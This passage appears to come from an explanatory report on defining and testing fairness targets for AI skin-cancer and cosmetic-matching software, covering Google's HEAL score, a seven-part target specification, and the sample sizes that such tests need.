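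When better software is not available, a developer can still raise sensitivity by lowering the cut-off, but this causes more false alarms. *Resource-constrained Fairness* asks why, if missing a cancer is a harm, people who propose a floor would not send everyone for follow-up. It answers that there are usually harms on both sides and resources are limited. In the worked example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% would lower specificity from 80% to about 68%. Each extra cancer found would bring about 44 more false alarms where 5% of people have cancer, and about 230 where 1% do.

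Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after them. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* recommends adjusting a group's cut-off when follow-up carries little risk, the benefit is large, a health professional checks the result and tests have shown that the software underdiagnoses that group. A second look by a dermatologist fits these conditions well, but a biopsy fits them less well because it leaves a scar.

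### Google's HEAL framework

Spitz, Chelliah and colleagues (2024) proposed a different aim in *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)*. They want a health tool to work best for the people whose health is worst. A group with poor access to doctors may need better software than everyone else to have the same chance of being healthy, so equal performance could leave its disadvantage in place.

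Schaekermann and Horn (2024), in *HEAL*, describe four steps:

1. Choose the groups and the measure of performance.
2. Measure how healthy each group already is.
3. Measure how well the tool performs for each group.
4. Estimate how likely it is that the tool performs better for groups in worse health.

The last step gives the HEAL score. Google tried it on a model that ranks 288 skin conditions from three photographs and some patient information. The test used 5,420 cases from primary care in the United States and skin cancer clinics in Australia, and measured top-3 accuracy against a panel of dermatologists. The health measures came from public databases. For race and ethnicity, the team used years of life lost per 100,000 people.

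The score was 80.5% across racial and ethnic groups and 92.1% across sexes. For conditions other than cancer, the score across age groups was 0.0%, because people over 70 had the worst health but the model did not do best for them (El Arab, Al Moosa and Sagbakken, 2025, *Economic, ethical, and regulatory dimensions of artificial intelligence in healthcare*). Averaging over all patients would have hidden this.

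Schaekermann and Horn acknowledge that a developer can raise the HEAL score by levelling down. In their example, group A has worse health than group B. One model scores 75% for A and 70% for B, and another 75% for A and 80% for B. The first gets the higher HEAL score, although it is no better for A and 10 points worse for B. They therefore recommend using the HEAL score with a rule that no group's results may get worse. They also say that it can't show whether a tool would reduce differences in health, since that depends on the care people receive before and after using the tool.

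The choice of health measure is a more serious problem for skin cancer. Suppose 25 in every 100,000 people in a light-skinned group get melanoma each year and each lose an average of 3 years of life. In a dark-skinned group, 1 in 100,000 gets it and loses 6 years. The light-skinned group loses 75 years per 100,000 and the dark-skinned group loses 6, so HEAL would count the light-skinned group as worse off. Software that found most melanomas on light skin and few on dark skin could get a high score, even though each dark-skinned patient loses twice as much life. Counting years lost per patient would instead show the dark-skinned group as worse off. Google's researchers mention that skin cancer outcomes are worse for minorities, which is true among patients but may not be true across whole populations.

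The score also depends more on the order of the groups than on the distance between them, so a model that does slightly better for the group in worse health can score as well as one that does much better. Google grouped people by race and ethnicity, which are poor guides to skin tone, so the 80.5% is weak evidence about dark skin.

HEAL's priority for people in worse health is still a sensible addition to a fairness target. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues similarly from human rights law that better average results are not enough if the people left worse off come disproportionately from the most disadvantaged groups. The priority is more useful for choosing which group's results to improve first than as a single score.

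### The seven parts of a target

Two teams can both ask for equal performance and reach opposite verdicts on the same software if they measure performance differently. In a contest to grade pneumonia from chest X-rays, *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* found no significant differences between patient groups in how well the winning model agreed with the reference standard, but two other fairness measures showed significant differences for some groups. The reverse was true of the runner-up, so which model was fairer depended on the measure.

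*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) reviewed 87 studies and other records on bias in diagnostic software. Five of the original studies defined their gaps clearly enough to compare, but their definitions differed too much to combine. The review recommends stating the chosen target, the tolerance and the cut-off. For skin software, a complete target needs seven parts.

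1. The trait and its measure. A Monk label, a Fitzpatrick type and a colorimeter reading can place the same person in different groups.
2. The grouping. On Fitzpatrick17k, moving the boundary between lighter and darker skin turned an apparent advantage for darker skin into a deficit. A developer can also do without groups and treat skin tone as a continuous quantity, as Paxton and colleagues did, but then needs a statistic that works without them.
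3. The reference standard. If dermatologists judge the photographs, software that shares their mistakes will seem correct.
4. The statistic. Equal AUROC, for example, permits a large gap in missed cancers at a single cut-off.
5. The rule of comparison. This could be equality within some margin, a floor, the best worst group, or a requirement that no group does worse than it does now.
6. The point of measurement. Testers can measure the model alone, the doctor who uses it, or what happens to the patient. Groh's classifier was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, yet it widened the gap among primary care physicians.
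7. The certainty required. Four cancers found out of five and 400 out of 500 are both 80%, but only the larger test rules out a sensitivity of 50%.

Developers usually test the model alone, partly because they seldom control what happens to patients. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship" with real-world outcomes. This is a strong reason to measure the doctor and the tool together when the tool only advises. The relationship is much closer when a triage tool discharges people without a doctor, because an answer of "benign" usually ends the investigation.

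The table fills in the seven parts for a tool that decides which patients with a suspicious spot see a dermatologist, and for a foundation matcher. The numbers are examples, and patients or customers should have a say in the judgement behind each one.

| | Melanoma triage tool | Shade matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Trait and measure | Skin tone, from a colorimeter reading beside the spot | Full skin colour (L*, a* and b*), measured on the bare face |
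| Grouping | ITA above 10, from 10 to −30, and below −30 | Four bands of lightness, each split into redder and yellower skin |
| Reference standard | Biopsy of every spot that a doctor or the software suspects, and follow-up of the rest | Instrument readings of the skin and of every shade in the range |
| Statistic | Sensitivity for melanoma, reported with specificity | Share of people whose recommended shade is at most 2 units further from their skin than the closest shade |
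| Rule of comparison | At least 85% in every group, and no group worse than with doctors alone | At least 80% in every group |
| Point of measurement | Whether the patient gets a referral | The shade recommended to a customer using their own phone at home |
| Certainty required | Whole 95% confidence interval above 85% | Whole 95% confidence interval above 80% |

The triage target sets a minimum sensitivity because sensitivity could be equal across groups but poor for all of them. The comparison with doctors stops a hospital from adopting software that makes any group's care worse. Someone who thinks a gap between groups is wrong in itself, even when they all meet the minimum, could add a limit on its size. The target should include spots on the palms, on the soles and under the nails, which DermaSensor's trial excluded. Reports should also give specificity, because a tool that referred everyone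 would pass the sensitivity test.

The shade matcher's statistic measures only how much the software contributes to a bad match, so the company should report gaps in its shade range separately. If customers want a shade that differs from their skin, the reference standard has to be the shade they choose in a blind test. A pore scorer would be harder to specify because people disagree about whether large pores are a fault.

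### How many cancers a test needs

The rule of comparison and the certainty required together determine how large a test must be. Suppose a classifier truly catches 85% of cancers on dark skin and 90% on light skin. The usual formula for the number of cancers needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 limits the test to a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% power). The middle bracket measures how much the two sensitivities vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cancers.

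DDI has 49 cancers on the lightest skin and 48 on the darkest, about a fourteenth of the number needed. A test on so few would have roughly an 11% chance of detecting the 5-point gap. If sensitivity on light skin were 90%, the gap would have to be about 22 points for a test on DDI to detect it reliably. DDI was large enough to reveal the very large gaps in DeepDerm and among the dermatologists, but a study on DDI that finds no significant gap cannot rule out differences that would lead to many deaths.

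Even with an unlimited number of cancers on light skin, the test would need about 400 on dark skin. At the rate DermaSensor's trial found melanomas and severely abnormal moles on skin types V and VI, finding 680 would take about 98,000 patients. Showing that software is fair takes almost as much evidence as showing that it is unfair. If the true sensitivity were 90% in both groups, ruling out a gap of 5 points in either direction with 80% power would take about 620 cancers per group.

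Testing against a floor requires far fewer melanomas. If the tool truly catches 95% of melanomas, about 80 per group give it an 80% chance of passing the test in the table, and it would have to flag at least 75 of them to pass. DDI has 48 cancers on the darkest skin, and a classifier would have to flag 46 of them to keep the whole interval above 85%. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 95% would do that a little over half the time. But a melanoma triage tool would have to be tested on melanomas, and most of those 48 are other cancers.

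The shade matcher's test is much easier to run because every volunteer supplies a result, whereas only patients with the disease count towards a test of sensitivity. If the software really gives 90% of people in each group an acceptable shade, testing about 110 volunteers per group, or fewer than 900 across all eight groups, would give it an 80% chance of passing.
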